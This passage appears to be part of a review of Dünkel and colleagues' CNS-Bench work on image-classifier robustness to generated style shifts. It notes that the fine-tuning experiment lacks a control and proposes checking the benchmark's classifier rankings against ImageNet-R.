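The fine-tuning result also lacks a control. Dünkel and colleagues compare the fine-tuned network only with the original, so some of the gain could come from the extra training or from generated images in general, not from the shifts. Training a second network on unshifted generated images for the same length of time would show how much the shifts contribute. A more direct test of the ranking claim would be to run the roughly 40 classifiers from CNS-Bench on ImageNet-R, whose styles inspired the benchmark's own, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of results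 for each style.
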